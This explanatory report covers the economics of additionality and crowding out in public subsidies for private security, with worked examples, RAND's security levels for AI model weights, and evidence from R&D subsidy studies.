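# Additionality and crowding out in government subsidies for private security

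## What do additionality and crowding out mean when the state pays for private security?

Governments in many countries pay part of what private organisations spend on security, such as cameras and gates at a place of worship or a company's cyber defences. Such a subsidy can buy protection that would not otherwise exist. It can also replace money that the organisation would have spent itself, in which case the public pays but security does not improve. Economists use "additionality" for the part of an activity that happens only because of the subsidy, and "crowding out" for a fall in the recipient's own spending that the subsidy causes.

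Suppose a firm plans to spend $100 million on security next year and receives $40 million from the government. It ends up spending $115 million, including the grant. The firm therefore spent $75 million of its own money, $25 million less than it had planned, and the grant raised total spending by $15 million. Dividing that $15 million by the $40 million grant gives an additionality ratio of 0.375. Each public dollar bought about 38 cents of extra security spending, so the state paid $2.67 for each extra dollar.

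The other $25 million of the grant went on inframarginal spending, meaning spending that would have happened anyway. Subsidising it changes nothing but who pays. The same plan and the same grant could have produced other outcomes:

| Outcome | Firm's own spending | Total spending | Additionality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | $100m | $100m | none |
| Full crowding out | $60m | $100m | 0 |
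| Partial crowding out | $75m | $115m | 0.375 |
| Own spending unchanged | $100m | $140m | 1 |
| Crowding in | $110m | $150m | 1.25 |

Crowding in, the last row, means that the subsidy causes the recipient to spend more of its own money. This could happen if the grant makes a large project affordable and the firm adds its own money to finish it. In every row, the ratio equals 1 plus the change in the firm's own spending as a fraction of the grant, so readers can calculate it from any study that reports both that change and the size of the subsidy.

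A grant with a ratio below 1 may still be well worth having, for example if the extra $15 million of security prevents $100 million of expected damage. The firm keeps the inframarginal $25 million and can pay it out or spend it on something else. But a security agency with a fixed budget has $25 million less for protecting anything else.

### The number that nobody observes

The calculation in the example depends on the counterfactual, the $100 million that the firm would have spent without the grant. In practice, nobody can observe this figure, and the obvious substitute is last year's budget. Suppose the firm spent $80 million last year and had already decided to spend $100 million this year because the threat was growing. An auditor who compares the two years finds a rise from $80 million to $115 million and credits the grant with $35 million, a ratio of 0.875. The grant actually added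 only $15 million, a ratio of 0.375.

Receipts also do not show how much security spending the subsidy added. The firm can produce invoices for $40 million of new equipment, all real and in use, and still have cut $25 million from the security budget that it funds itself. It costs little to ask the firm what it would have done without the subsidy, but the firm has an interest in the answer. *Incentivising Innovation and Adoption of ICT* (Valbonesi and Biagi, 2016), a study for the European Commission of vouchers that help small firms buy digital services, cites an English programme whose evaluators asked recipients. In 39% of cases, the firms said they could not have introduced their new products or processes without the support. That figure relies on the firms' own accounts of what would have happened. Valbonesi and Biagi suggest also comparing recipients with firms that got no voucher,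 but they say that finding the right comparison group is probably the hardest task in evaluating such a scheme.

### Why governments pay at all

The usual justification for a subsidy is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. The owner of a valuable asset weighs the price of protecting it against their own loss from a theft. If a theft would also hurt customers, suppliers or the country at large, the owner leaves out that harm and buys less protection than would be best for society.

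The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), made this argument for cybersecurity in general. Damage spreads from the attacked firm to its business partners, and many firms share the same software weaknesses. The Council concluded that private firms rationally underinvest. It estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, but this figure measures damage, not how much firms underspend. To value the harm to a single victim, the Council looked at how share prices moved after news of 290 incidents at 186 listed firms. Share prices can reflect what shareholders expect to lose, but they don't include harm to everyone else, and the case for a subsidy depends on that harm.

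Writers on AI policy have applied the same reasoning to the companies that build the most advanced models. An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that these companies bear only a fraction of the potential harm from a compromise of their systems. For example, if a foreign power planted a backdoor in an AI system for use in wartime, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. The essay adds that competition further discourages investment in security, because a company that spends heavily on it falls behind rivals that do not. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if the public never learns of a breach, national security may be damaged while the company loses neither money nor reputation. These are arguments about incentives, and IFP's essay, which advocates a large federal programme, does not estimate the fraction of harm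 that companies bear.

The externality can also be negative. Where attackers choose among targets, one owner's precautions can raise the risk to others, as when a thief who meets a good lock tries the house next door. Owners may then buy too much security. This is plausible when a criminal is looking for any victim who will pay, but less so when a state wants one particular company's secrets.

Even if the externality is real and large, a given subsidy may not add anything. Suppose a security measure costs $10 million and would reduce expected losses from theft by $30 million, of which $6 million would otherwise fall on the owner. The owner will not buy it without help, although its total benefit exceeds its cost, and a subsidy of a little over $4 million would change that decision. If the owner's share of the avoided loss were $12 million instead, the owner would buy the measure unaided.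 Outsiders would still gain $18 million, but the same subsidy would pay for something that was going to happen anyway. A subsidy is additional only if it changes the owner's decision, and the size of the harm to outsiders does not show whether it does.

Developers of AI models have reasons to guard them. A closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI. Some protection would therefore exist without a subsidy, though how much is unclear. The way officials choose recipients can make it more likely that a subsidy pays for this protection. Valbonesi and Biagi warn that a selection committee has an incentive to favour firms that look likely to succeed, however little the support changes, because those firms make the programme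 look good. In security, the applicant with the most convincing plan may well be one that would have carried it out without the subsidy.

The argument also does not favor subsidies over other things a government could do. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reviews seven American regimes that make firms in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care adopt security standards. The founders of these regimes also believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards, but they responded with requirements, audits and penalties, which leave firms to pay most of the cost.

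### Model weights and the five security levels

In the AI case, the asset at issue is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in one or more files, and whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains why they are such an attractive target. Producing them takes data, algorithms and an enormous amount of computing. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only knowledge of the model's structure, which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, at an estimated cost then of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). A thief can also run the model without the developer's safeguards.

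RAND sorted defences into five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers that it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists who make a moderate effort or do not aim at this target in particular |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
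| SL4 | The standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

Security requirements rise more sharply at the higher levels. RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies, describes the SL5 attacker as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and said reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but they leave open whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough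 without the government.

Firms cannot buy some of what the upper levels require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers lack the access to classified threat intelligence that governments have. When the state provides such support in kind, meaning as goods or services instead of money, it does not crowd out the firm's own spending on the same item because there is none, though the firm could still economise elsewhere.

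The levels rest on expert judgement, mainly interviews with about thirty specialists, rather than measurement. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### Extra spending and extra safety

Evaluators of subsidies separate three kinds of effect. Input additionality is extra spending or effort, which the ratio of 0.375 measures. Output additionality is extra results, which for security means assets that are harder to steal. Behavioural additionality is a lasting change in how the recipient operates, such as continuing to hire outside teams to attack its own systems after the grant has ended. The OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* recommended that evaluators of research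 subsidies look at behaviour as well as spending and output.

Definitions of additionality vary, which can mislead readers. Falk, in *Behavioural Additionality Effects of R&D Subsidies*, uses input additionality to mean that companies spend more of their *own* resources than they would have spent anyway. By that definition, the firm in the example shows no additionality because its own spending fell, but measured by total spending, it shows $15 million.

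A security subsidy can easily pass the input test and fail the output test. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to bribery and armed break-in, and stressed that spending more on one category does not make up for a gap in another. If the extra $15 million goes into fences and guards while a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a badly protected server, total spending has risen but the weights are as easy to steal as before. The money may also raise the pay of existing security engineers without adding staff. An attacker may also want the know-how behind a model rather than its weights, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that this can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

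Security can also improve with little extra spending, because some of the strongest measures cost little money but are very inconvenient. Several of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens. A company could do that with hardly any change in its security budget, though its research would slow down. A subsidy conditional on such a step might improve security considerably while barely changing the spending figures.

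Output additionality would be the better test, but no one can observe it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by December 2025, although RAND had already counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model. The absence of known thefts is weak evidence of good security because, according to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers go undetected for years. Evaluators must therefore use substitutes, such as testing whether a hired team of attackers can get in.

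Timing complicates both tests. Valbonesi and Biagi expect effects on inputs to appear within a year or two and effects on outputs after three to five years. Some security projects take even longer, such as the facilities and hardware that Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on, which a company must plan years ahead. Suppose a firm would have built a $40 million secure facility in 2029, but a grant for the full cost leads it to build in 2027 instead. An evaluator who looks only at 2027 would find a ratio of 1, while one who waits until 2030 would find a ratio of 0, because the firm no longer spent its own $40 million in 2029. Both calculations are correct, but they leave out the benefit of having the weights better protected for two extra years.

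## When does economic theory predict that a subsidy will add to private spending?

A firm that weighs costs against benefits buys security until one more dollar of it brings the firm only a dollar of benefit. A subsidy adds to total spending if it changes the firm's decision about that last dollar. This depends on how the government pays, how quickly the benefits of extra security fall, whether the firm can buy security in small amounts, and what other firms do.

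### One firm and four designs

Suppose that spending x million dollars on security brings a firm a private benefit of 20√x million dollars. The first $100 million is worth $200 million to the firm, but the firm would have to spend $400 million to double that benefit. One more dollar of spending brings a benefit of 10/√x dollars, which falls to one dollar when x is 100. Without a subsidy, the firm therefore spends $100 million.

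The government could support this firm in several ways:

| Design | Total spending | Firm's own spending | Public cost | Additionality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | $100m | $100m | none | none |
| Lump sum of $40m | $100m | $60m | $40m | 0 |
| 50% match without a cap | $400m | $200m | $200m | 1.5 |
| 50% match, capped at $40m of public money | $100m | $60m | $40m | 0 |
| 50% match only on spending above $100m | $400m | $250m | $150m | 2 |

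The $40 million lump sum pays only for inframarginal spending, which the firm would have done anyway. Requiring the firm to spend the grant on security has no effect, because it already planned to spend $100 million. Any dollar beyond that would still cost the firm a dollar and bring it less than a dollar of benefit. The requirement would matter only if the grant exceeded the firm's own plan. A grant of $150 million would raise total spending from $100 million to $150 million, adding $0.33 of spending per dollar of grant.

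Under the uncapped match, the firm pays 50 cents for each dollar of security, so it keeps buying until the benefit of the last dollar falls to 50 cents, which happens at $400 million. The firm's own spending doubles, which is crowding in.

With this cap, the match works like the lump sum. The public money runs out when total spending reaches $80 million. Beyond that point the firm pays full price, as it would without a subsidy, so it stops at $100 million. The cap would have to exceed $50 million to increase total spending. With a cap of $80 million, total spending would be $160 million and the ratio 0.75.

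The last design pays nothing toward the first $100 million, which the firm would have spent anyway. But the government has to know that figure to set the threshold correctly. If officials set the threshold at $60 million by mistake, the firm still spends $400 million, but the public cost rises to $170 million and the ratio falls to 1.76. If they set it above $200 million, the firm ignores the offer, because it would have to spend too much at full price before the match began.

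A high ratio does not mean the extra security is worth its cost. Raising security spending from $100 million to $400 million costs $300 million and brings the firm only $200 million of benefit, so it is worthwhile for society only if outsiders gain at least $100 million.

### How strongly the firm responds to a lower price

The large response to the uncapped match comes from the square root in the example. Halving the price quadruples spending, which is a price elasticity of 2, meaning that a 1% fall in the price raises spending by about 2%. Economic theory does not imply that security spending is this elastic.

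Suppose instead that the firm expects to lose 10,000/x million dollars from theft if it spends x million on security. It again chooses to spend $100 million, which leaves expected losses of $100 million. The elasticity is now 0.5, so a 50% match raises total spending by only $41 million, to $141 million, of which the public pays $71 million.

| Price elasticity | Total with uncapped 50% match | Public cost | Additionality ratio |
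|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $400m | $200m | 1.5 |
| 1 | $200m | $100m | 1 |
| 0.5 | $141m | $71m | 0.59 |
| 0 | $100m | $50m | 0 |

An uncapped match therefore produces crowding in only if the elasticity is above 1. But a match on spending above $100 million has a ratio of 2 whenever the firm responds at all, because the government pays half of each extra dollar and nothing else. The elasticity still determines how much security this match adds, which is $300 million in the original example and $41 million in the less elastic one. The lump sum and the match capped at $40 million add no security at any elasticity, because the firm already planned to spend more than the subsidy covers.

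### Projects that a firm builds whole or not at all

The calculations so far assume that the firm can buy security a dollar at a time. But some security projects are indivisible, such as a secure facility that may protect nothing if only half of it is built.

Without a subsidy, a firm will not build a facility that costs $500 million but is worth only $350 million to the firm. A $100 million grant would not change that decision, because the firm would still have to pay $400 million. With a grant of just over $150 million, the firm would build the facility, and total spending would rise by $500 million, or about $3.33 per dollar of subsidy. Any larger grant only replaces the firm's own money, so the increase per dollar of subsidy falls to $2 for a $250 million grant and to $1 if the government pays for everything.

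If the facility is instead worth $520 million to the firm, the firm would build it unaided and any subsidy is wasted. The two cases may look the same to an official, who sees an expensive facility and an application for help in both. If the official pays $150 million to one firm of each kind, the government spends $300 million and gets one additional facility, so the programme's ratio is 1.67.

Indivisibility also changes which designs work. The firm builds only if the total payment covers the gap between the cost and its private benefit, so a subsidy that falls slightly short has no effect, whereas in the smooth example even a small subsidy could have a small effect. A lump sum of $150 million, paid on condition that the firm builds, has the same effect as a 30% match, and a cap does no harm as long as it is at least $150 million.

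### Firms that cannot raise the money

Both examples also assume that the firm can finance any spending that pays for itself. Suppose instead that the firm with the square-root benefit wants to spend $100 million but can raise only $60 million. A lump-sum grant of $40 million now raises total spending from $60 million to $100 million, so the ratio is 1, whereas the same grant to a firm with ample funds had a ratio of 0. A larger grant has a lower ratio, because the firm uses anything beyond $40 million to replace its own money. With a grant of $80 million, the ratio is 0.5.

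The uncapped match is less effective for this firm. The firm can put in only its $60 million, so total spending stops at $120 million and the ratio is 1, compared with 1.5 for the firm with ample funds. A shortage of money therefore strengthens the case for a lump sum but weakens the case for a match.

A limit on how much the firm can raise can also reverse the conclusion about whether a grant for the facility adds to spending. If the facility is worth $520 million to a firm that can raise only $400 million, a $100 million grant makes construction possible and has a ratio of 5. But the firm would also build with a $100 million loan, which it could repay if the facility's benefits bring in cash. The model predicts that lump sums will add less at rich firms than at poor ones. The best evidence for this prediction comes from fields other than security.

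### The Gordon–Loeb model of security investment

In the best-known economic model of cybersecurity spending, by the accounting scholars Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, a firm that invests nothing faces a probability v of a breach that would cause a loss L. Investing z lowers the probability to S(z, v), which reduces the expected loss by (v − S)L. The firm chooses z to maximize this reduction minus the cost z.

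Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad classes of the function S, the best investment never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, which reviews the model, mathematicians later extended the result to many other functions, while other researchers found functions for which it fails. An official could not use the 37% ceiling as an estimate of what a rational firm would spend without a subsidy, because the best investment may be far below it.

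For example, suppose that a breach would cost a firm $800 million and has a 50% probability without investment, so the expected loss is $400 million, and that investing z million divides that probability by 1 + z/100. The firm would then do best to invest $100 million, or 25% of the expected loss, which halves the probability of a breach. With an uncapped 50% match, the firm would raise total spending to $183 million. The public would pay $91 million of that, so the ratio of added spending to subsidy would be 0.91. This breach-probability function belongs to one of Gordon and Loeb's classes and implies a weaker response than the square-root example.

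With the same function, a firm whose expected loss is below $100 million invests nothing, because even the first dollar of security saves it less than a dollar. A subsidy therefore has no private spending to crowd out. If the firm's expected loss is $80 million, a 50% match leads it to spend $26 million in total, all of it additional, and the ratio is 2. A lump sum of $10 million that it must spend on security has a ratio of 1. The model predicts more additionality among firms that now spend nothing than among those that already spend heavily, though firms with little to lose may not be the ones the government most wants to protect.

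*Investing in Cybersecurity* also describes an extension to externalities. In the example, suppose that outsiders face an expected loss of $500 million on top of the firm's $400 million. The best investment for society is now $200 million, but the firm still spends $100 million because its own costs and benefits have not changed. A match of 56%, which is the outsiders' share of the combined loss, would lead it to spend the full $200 million. The public would pay $111 million for $100 million of extra spending, a ratio of 0.9. A lump sum of $111 million would raise total spending only to $111 million. The match is the best possible policy in this model even though its ratio is below 1, because the extra $100 million of spending prevents $150 million of expected losses.

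These results assume that the firm can buy security in small amounts, that returns diminish smoothly and that the likelihood of an attack doesn't depend on what other firms do. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the model's assumptions to allow for attacks that come in waves. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) adds attackers who move to another target and defences that several parties share. Returns may not diminish smoothly when a firm is protecting itself against the most capable attackers. RAND warns that spending to defend one route of attack does not make up for a gap in another, which suggests that some defences achieve little until they are complete. For those defences, the case of the indivisible facility is a better guide.

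### Security that several firms pay for together

Firms sometimes share a defence, such as a jointly funded centre that warns them all about attacks. Each firm benefits from the centre's total budget, regardless of who paid. Economists call this a public good, and their most striking prediction of full crowding out concerns public goods.

In *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, Warr (1983) proved that moving income from one contributor to another does not change the total amount of a public good, even if the contributors have different preferences. In *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, Warr (1982) found that charitable donors respond to small government transfers by cutting their gifts dollar for dollar. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) generalised the result and showed that a redistribution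 large enough to change who contributes also changes the total.

To see why the result holds, suppose two companies each give $10 million to the warning centre. The government then taxes each company $3 million and passes the $6 million to the centre. If both companies cut their gifts to $7 million, the centre still has $20 million and each company has as much left for other purposes as before. The tax gives neither company any new options, and the outcome each preferred is still available. Each company therefore chooses that outcome again, and the public money has a ratio of 0.

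If the government taxed each company $15 million instead, the companies could cut their gifts only to zero. The centre's budget would rise from $20 million to $30 million, and the ratio would be 0.33.

Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), reviewing the theorem in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, stress that the redistribution must take place among contributors, all of whom must go on contributing. Security subsidies usually fail this condition because the money comes from general taxpayers, most of whom give nothing to the defence in question. Crowding out can still be severe. Suppose that one company funds the centre alone and wants to devote a fifth of all available resources to it, including other people's gifts to the centre. With $100 million of its own, it gives $20 million. If the government adds $10 million from general taxation, the company wants the centre to have a fifth of $110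 million, or $22 million, so it cuts its own gift to $12 million. The centre's total funding rises by only $2 million, a ratio of 0.2.

The theorem also concerns payments that leave the price of contributing unchanged. Warr noted that the government could achieve a real transfer by changing donors' marginal incentives, but a match does not always change them. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, compare several ways of financing a subsidy. In one example, ten companies each receive 50 cents back for every dollar they give to the centre, and each pays a tenth of the subsidy's cost in tax. Giving another dollar brings a company 50 cents back and adds 5 cents to its tax bill, so the extra dollar of funding costs it 55 cents. Andreoni and Bergstrom prove that, under this arrangement, a higher subsidy rate increases total funding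 as long as each contributor would want more of both the public good and private consumption if it had more money.

Now suppose the government fixes the taxes in advance and gives the centre whatever remains after paying the subsidies. When a company gives another dollar, it gets 50 cents back, but the government's payment to the centre falls by 50 cents. The company has paid a net 50 cents for 50 cents of extra funding, so the match has not made contributing any cheaper. Small subsidies of this kind have no effect. A security agency would create the same problem if it funded a match with money it would otherwise have spent on the same defence.

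Many economists found full crowding out implausible. James Andreoni argued that people also get satisfaction from the act of giving, which he called a "warm glow". A donor who values their own gift does not regard a government payment as a perfect replacement for it. Crowding out is therefore incomplete in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990).

Andreoni also ran a laboratory experiment, *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, in which a tax on the participants funded part of a public good. The theory predicted that the tax would not change the total, but crowding out was incomplete and the taxed participants cooperated significantly more. He took this as evidence that people get some private benefit from contributing. In a later experiment, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie found only a weak benefit of this kind, known as warm glow,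 and concluded that concern for the good itself largely explains why people give.

A company presumably feels no warm glow, but its contribution may bring it other benefits, such as influence over how the centre works or reassurance for its customers. These would have the same effect in the model. Company size could also matter. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality depends on contributors ignoring how their own decisions affect prices, which may be a poor assumption where a few companies employ many of the available specialists. Barbieri and Malueg find that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. If it is more, the ratio is negative and the public payment reduces total spending.

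Nonprofits, such as the places of worship that receive security grants, get much of their money from donors, so the effect of a grant also depends on how donations change. In *The extent to which government grants to nonprofit organizations crowd-out or crowd-in*, Gayle (2024) separates a grant's effect on donors from its effect on fundraising. Donors may give less because they think the organisation needs less, or more because they take the grant as a sign of quality. The organisation may also put more or less effort into fundraising. Gayle fitted a model of these effects to data on American nonprofits and found that grants could crowd donations out or in, depending on the donors and on how strongly nonprofits competed for them. These results concern donations in general, not security budgets.

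### When one firm's protection changes another firm's return

Even firms that share no defence can affect one another. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, consider two airlines deciding whether to screen the bags checked in with them. Screening costs c. An airline that doesn't screen has a probability p of losing a plane to a bomb in one of its own bags, and a probability q of passing a bomb to the other airline, which has no time to screen transferred bags. A bomb causes a loss L, and a second bomb would not add to the loss.

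In their numerical example, p is 0.2, q is 0.1, L is 1,000 and c is 185, in any unit of money. If the other airline screens, screening removes an expected loss of 200 and is worth its cost of 185. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is a 10% chance that one of its bags will destroy the plane anyway, in which case the airline's own precautions achieve nothing. The value of screening therefore falls by a tenth, to 180, which is less than its cost.

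There are two stable outcomes. Either both airlines screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does, with an expected loss of 280 each. Both airlines prefer the first outcome, but neither wants to screen alone.

If neither airline is screening at first, a subsidy of just over 5 is enough to get one to invest. Screening is then worth 200 to the other, which invests without a subsidy. Total spending rises from 0 to 370, so the ratio is about 74. Once both airlines have invested, the first would continue even without the subsidy.

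This ratio depends on the cost of screening falling within a narrow range. If screening cost 210, the second airline would not follow, because screening would be worth at most 200 to it. The subsidy would be wasted if screening cost less than 180, because both airlines would invest without it, or if screening cost 185 and both were already screening. Even in the favourable case, a subsidy may be unnecessary. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a regulation could also move every firm to the better outcome, as could an industry association that required its members to screen.

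With ten airlines but the same equations and values of p, q, L and c, an airline will screen without a subsidy once three others do. A subsidy of a little over 4 to each of three airlines therefore leads the other seven to screen at their own expense. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, define the "minimum critical coalition" as the smallest group whose screening leads all the others to screen, and show that it is the cheapest such group to subsidize.

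Computer networks are harder to tip than airlines because a virus on one machine can infect all the others, while a bomb can destroy only one plane. In a group of ten owners, the value of protection to one owner falls from 200 to 77 if none of the others protect their machines. Getting the first owner to invest then takes a subsidy of 108, compared with about 4 for an airline. As the network grows, the value of protecting one machine among unprotected ones approaches zero, and the subsidy needed approaches the whole cost of protection.

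In other settings, one party's protection makes protection less attractive to others. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a disease that spreads only from person to person: if enough people are vaccinated, the rest have little reason to get vaccinated. Even a subsidy that works perfectly on its recipients could then reduce spending by everyone else. Burglar alarms can have the opposite effect, because they divert thieves to the neighbours, who then have a stronger reason to buy alarms.

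These interactions can mislead an evaluator who compares recipients with non-recipients. In the two-airline example, both airlines end up spending 185, although only one received the subsidy. The comparison would suggest a ratio of 0, even though the subsidy caused all of the spending. With vaccination, the comparison would overstate the subsidy's effect, since the unsubsidized group would include people who decided against the vaccine because others took it.

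## What has research on R&D subsidies found, and how does it estimate what firms would have spent?

Comparisons between recipients and other firms also mislead because the two groups differed before the government paid anything. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1950s in studies of subsidies for research and development (R&D). Governments justify these subsidies, like those for security, by benefits that the firm cannot capture.

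Firms with a promising project are more likely to apply for an R&D grant, and agencies are more likely to pick them. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, describe the same pressure to back likely successes that Valbonesi and Biagi warned of in voucher schemes. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, found that larger firms and firms that seemed to do more research won more grants from the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), through which American agencies reserve part of their research budgets for small firms. Congress's auditors may have added to the pressure to back likely successes in 1992, when they noted that fewer of the Defense Department's SBIR projects reached the market than other agencies', and asked whether the department should put more emphasis on commercial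 success. Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, points out that a manager could raise that figure by funding safer projects.

Suppose each recipient gets $2 million and spends $12 million of its own money on R&D, while the average unsubsidised firm spends $8 million. The grant seems to have brought in $4 million of private money, an additionality ratio of 3. But if each recipient would have spent $13 million without the grant, the grant displaced $1 million of private money and the true ratio is 0.5.

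### Four ways to estimate the counterfactual

Matching compares each recipient with an unsubsidised firm that is similar in size, industry and past R&D spending. Researchers often find these matches using a propensity score, the estimated probability that a firm with given characteristics receives a grant. If the matched firms in the example spend $11 million, the estimated effect falls to $1 million and the ratio to 1.5. Matching gives the right answer only if the data include everything that influences both the grant and the spending, and datasets don't record a firm's unpublished ideas.

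Difference-in-differences compares changes in spending instead of levels. Suppose the recipients' own spending rose from $11 million before the grant to $12 million after it, while the matched firms' spending rose from $10 million to $11 million. Both increases are $1 million, so the estimated effect is zero and the ratio is 1. The method removes the effect of any advantage that stays constant over time, such as better management. It works only if both groups' spending would have grown equally without the subsidy, which is untrue if firms apply when they are about to expand. The recipients in the example were going to increase their spending by $2 million anyway, so even this estimate is too high.

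An instrumental variable is something that changes a firm's chance of a grant but has no other connection with its own R&D spending. An agency's budget might qualify. Suppose 40% of applicants win grants at well-funded agencies and 20% at poorly funded ones, and applicants to the well-funded agencies spend $0.2 million less of their own money on average. The extra grants went to only a fifth of those applicants, so each grant must have reduced own spending by $1 million, which gives the correct ratio of 0.5. The method fails if budgets and firms' spending move together for another reason, such as legislators giving more money to agencies in booming fields.

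Regression discontinuity compares firms whose applications reviewers scored just above and just below the cutoff for a grant. If the cutoff is 70, firms that scored 70 or 71 should closely resemble firms that scored 68 or 69, so a gap in their later spending shows the grant's effect. The comparison is invalid if anyone can adjust scores to get favoured applications past the cutoff. The result applies only to borderline applicants. The highest-scoring applicants may include those most likely to go ahead without help, so the ratio for the whole programme could be lower. The method requires data on rejected applicants, which Wallsten urged American agencies to release.

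### The older studies

Most older studies used ordinary regression, which adjusts for recorded differences such as sales and industry but not for unrecorded ones. David and colleagues assembled 33 results from 35 years of research. Eleven reported net substitution, meaning companies cut their own R&D when public funding rose. Nine of the 19 results for firms or single laboratories showed this, compared with 2 of the 14 for whole industries or countries.

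Part of that gap may not be real. When a technology becomes promising, both the government and companies spend more on it, so their spending rises together even if neither causes the other. Public money can also drive up research staff's pay, which raises companies' spending in dollars. David and colleagues declined to give an overall estimate and criticized researchers for not making clear what experiment they were trying to imitate.

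Few of these studies give a figure in dollars per dollar. The table converts figures from some that do, as described by David and colleagues or listed in a later survey, *Assessing the Effect of Public Subsidies on Firm R&D Investment* (Zúñiga-Vicente, Alonso-Borrego and colleagues, 2014).

| Data | Change in private R&D per extra public dollar | Additionality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 137 US laboratories, 1987 | +$2.29 | 3.29 |
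| US manufacturing industries, 1963 to 1972 | +$0.07 to +$0.74 | 1.07 to 1.74 |
| US economy, 1949 to 1981 (government contracts) | +$0.27 | 1.27 |
| US industries, allowing for fixed differences between them | −$0.08 | 0.92 |

None of these figures deserves much weight on its own. The economist Frank Lichtenberg, for example, also used national data but found no effect of public R&D once he accounted for the research that companies do to sell to the government. In another study, of 169 American manufacturers, he found in a weighted regression that government contracts were associated with higher private R&D. When he used an instrumental variable on the same firms, he found that contracts reduced private R&D.

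Edwin Mansfield and Lorne Switzer asked R&D executives at 25 firms about federal money for energy research. Their answers implied that an extra federal dollar raised the firms' own spending by 6 cents a year for two years, while a one-dollar cut reduced it by 25 cents over the first two years and by another 19 cents in the third. If the executives' accounts are accurate, a temporary subsidy could leave private spending lower after it ends than it was before.

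### Matching and growth rates in France and Britain

The choice of method matters a great deal in *Additionality or crowding-out?* (Marino, Lhuillery and colleagues, 2016), a study of French companies from 1993 to 2009. The study compares 7,556 firms without R&D subsidies to 2,535 that received only a subsidy and 2,078 that received both a subsidy and an R&D tax credit. It matches firms on characteristics including size, industry, past R&D and past subsidies.

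Marino and colleagues found that, after matching, firms that received only a subsidy spent about 39% more of their own money on R&D than unsubsidised firms. This advantage disappeared when they compared growth in own spending instead. Own spending grew no differently in firms with small grants than in unsubsidised firms, and most of the other comparisons showed slower growth in subsidised firms. Among firms without the tax credit, where the differences were significant, subsidised firms' own R&D spending was about 9% to 21% lower than if it had grown at the comparison firms' rate. The results probably reversed because the government subsidised firms that already did more research, in ways the matching variables did not capture.

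Marino and colleagues put more trust in the growth figures and concluded that the subsidies produced either no additionality, meaning no increase in the firm's *own* spending (a ratio of about 1), or substitution (a ratio below 1). It is impossible to say how far below 1, because they report percentages of the firm's R&D rather than euros per euro of subsidy.

The effect also varied with the size of the subsidy. Among firms that also had the tax credit, subsidies between €145,000 and €1.8 million were associated with lower spending from the firms' own funds, while a few firms that received more than €10 million spent more. Crowding out was generally stronger among firms with both kinds of support, and it seems to have worsened after 2004, when France made the credit more generous. An official who looks at one subsidy alone could therefore overestimate how much it adds at a firm that receives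 another.

In *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, Ugur and Trushin (2022) studied 43,650 British firms from 1998 to 2012. They compared subsidised firms with unsubsidised ones, weighting the latter so that the average, spread and skew of the two groups' recorded characteristics matched. This method doesn't account for unrecorded differences. They found additionality among some firms but no significant effect among larger, older and more research-intensive ones, which received over 85% of the money. Subsidies also had less effect on basic research than on applied research, and less effect during economic crises.

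In Ugur and Trushin's explanation, a productive firm knows that its project is worth doing but the agency does not, so the firm can collect the subsidy and add little effort of its own. Firms are less sure of any return in basic research and during crises, and a cautious firm then responds less to a given subsidy. Ugur and Trushin note that subsidies may therefore do least in some of the cases where the argument for them is strongest.

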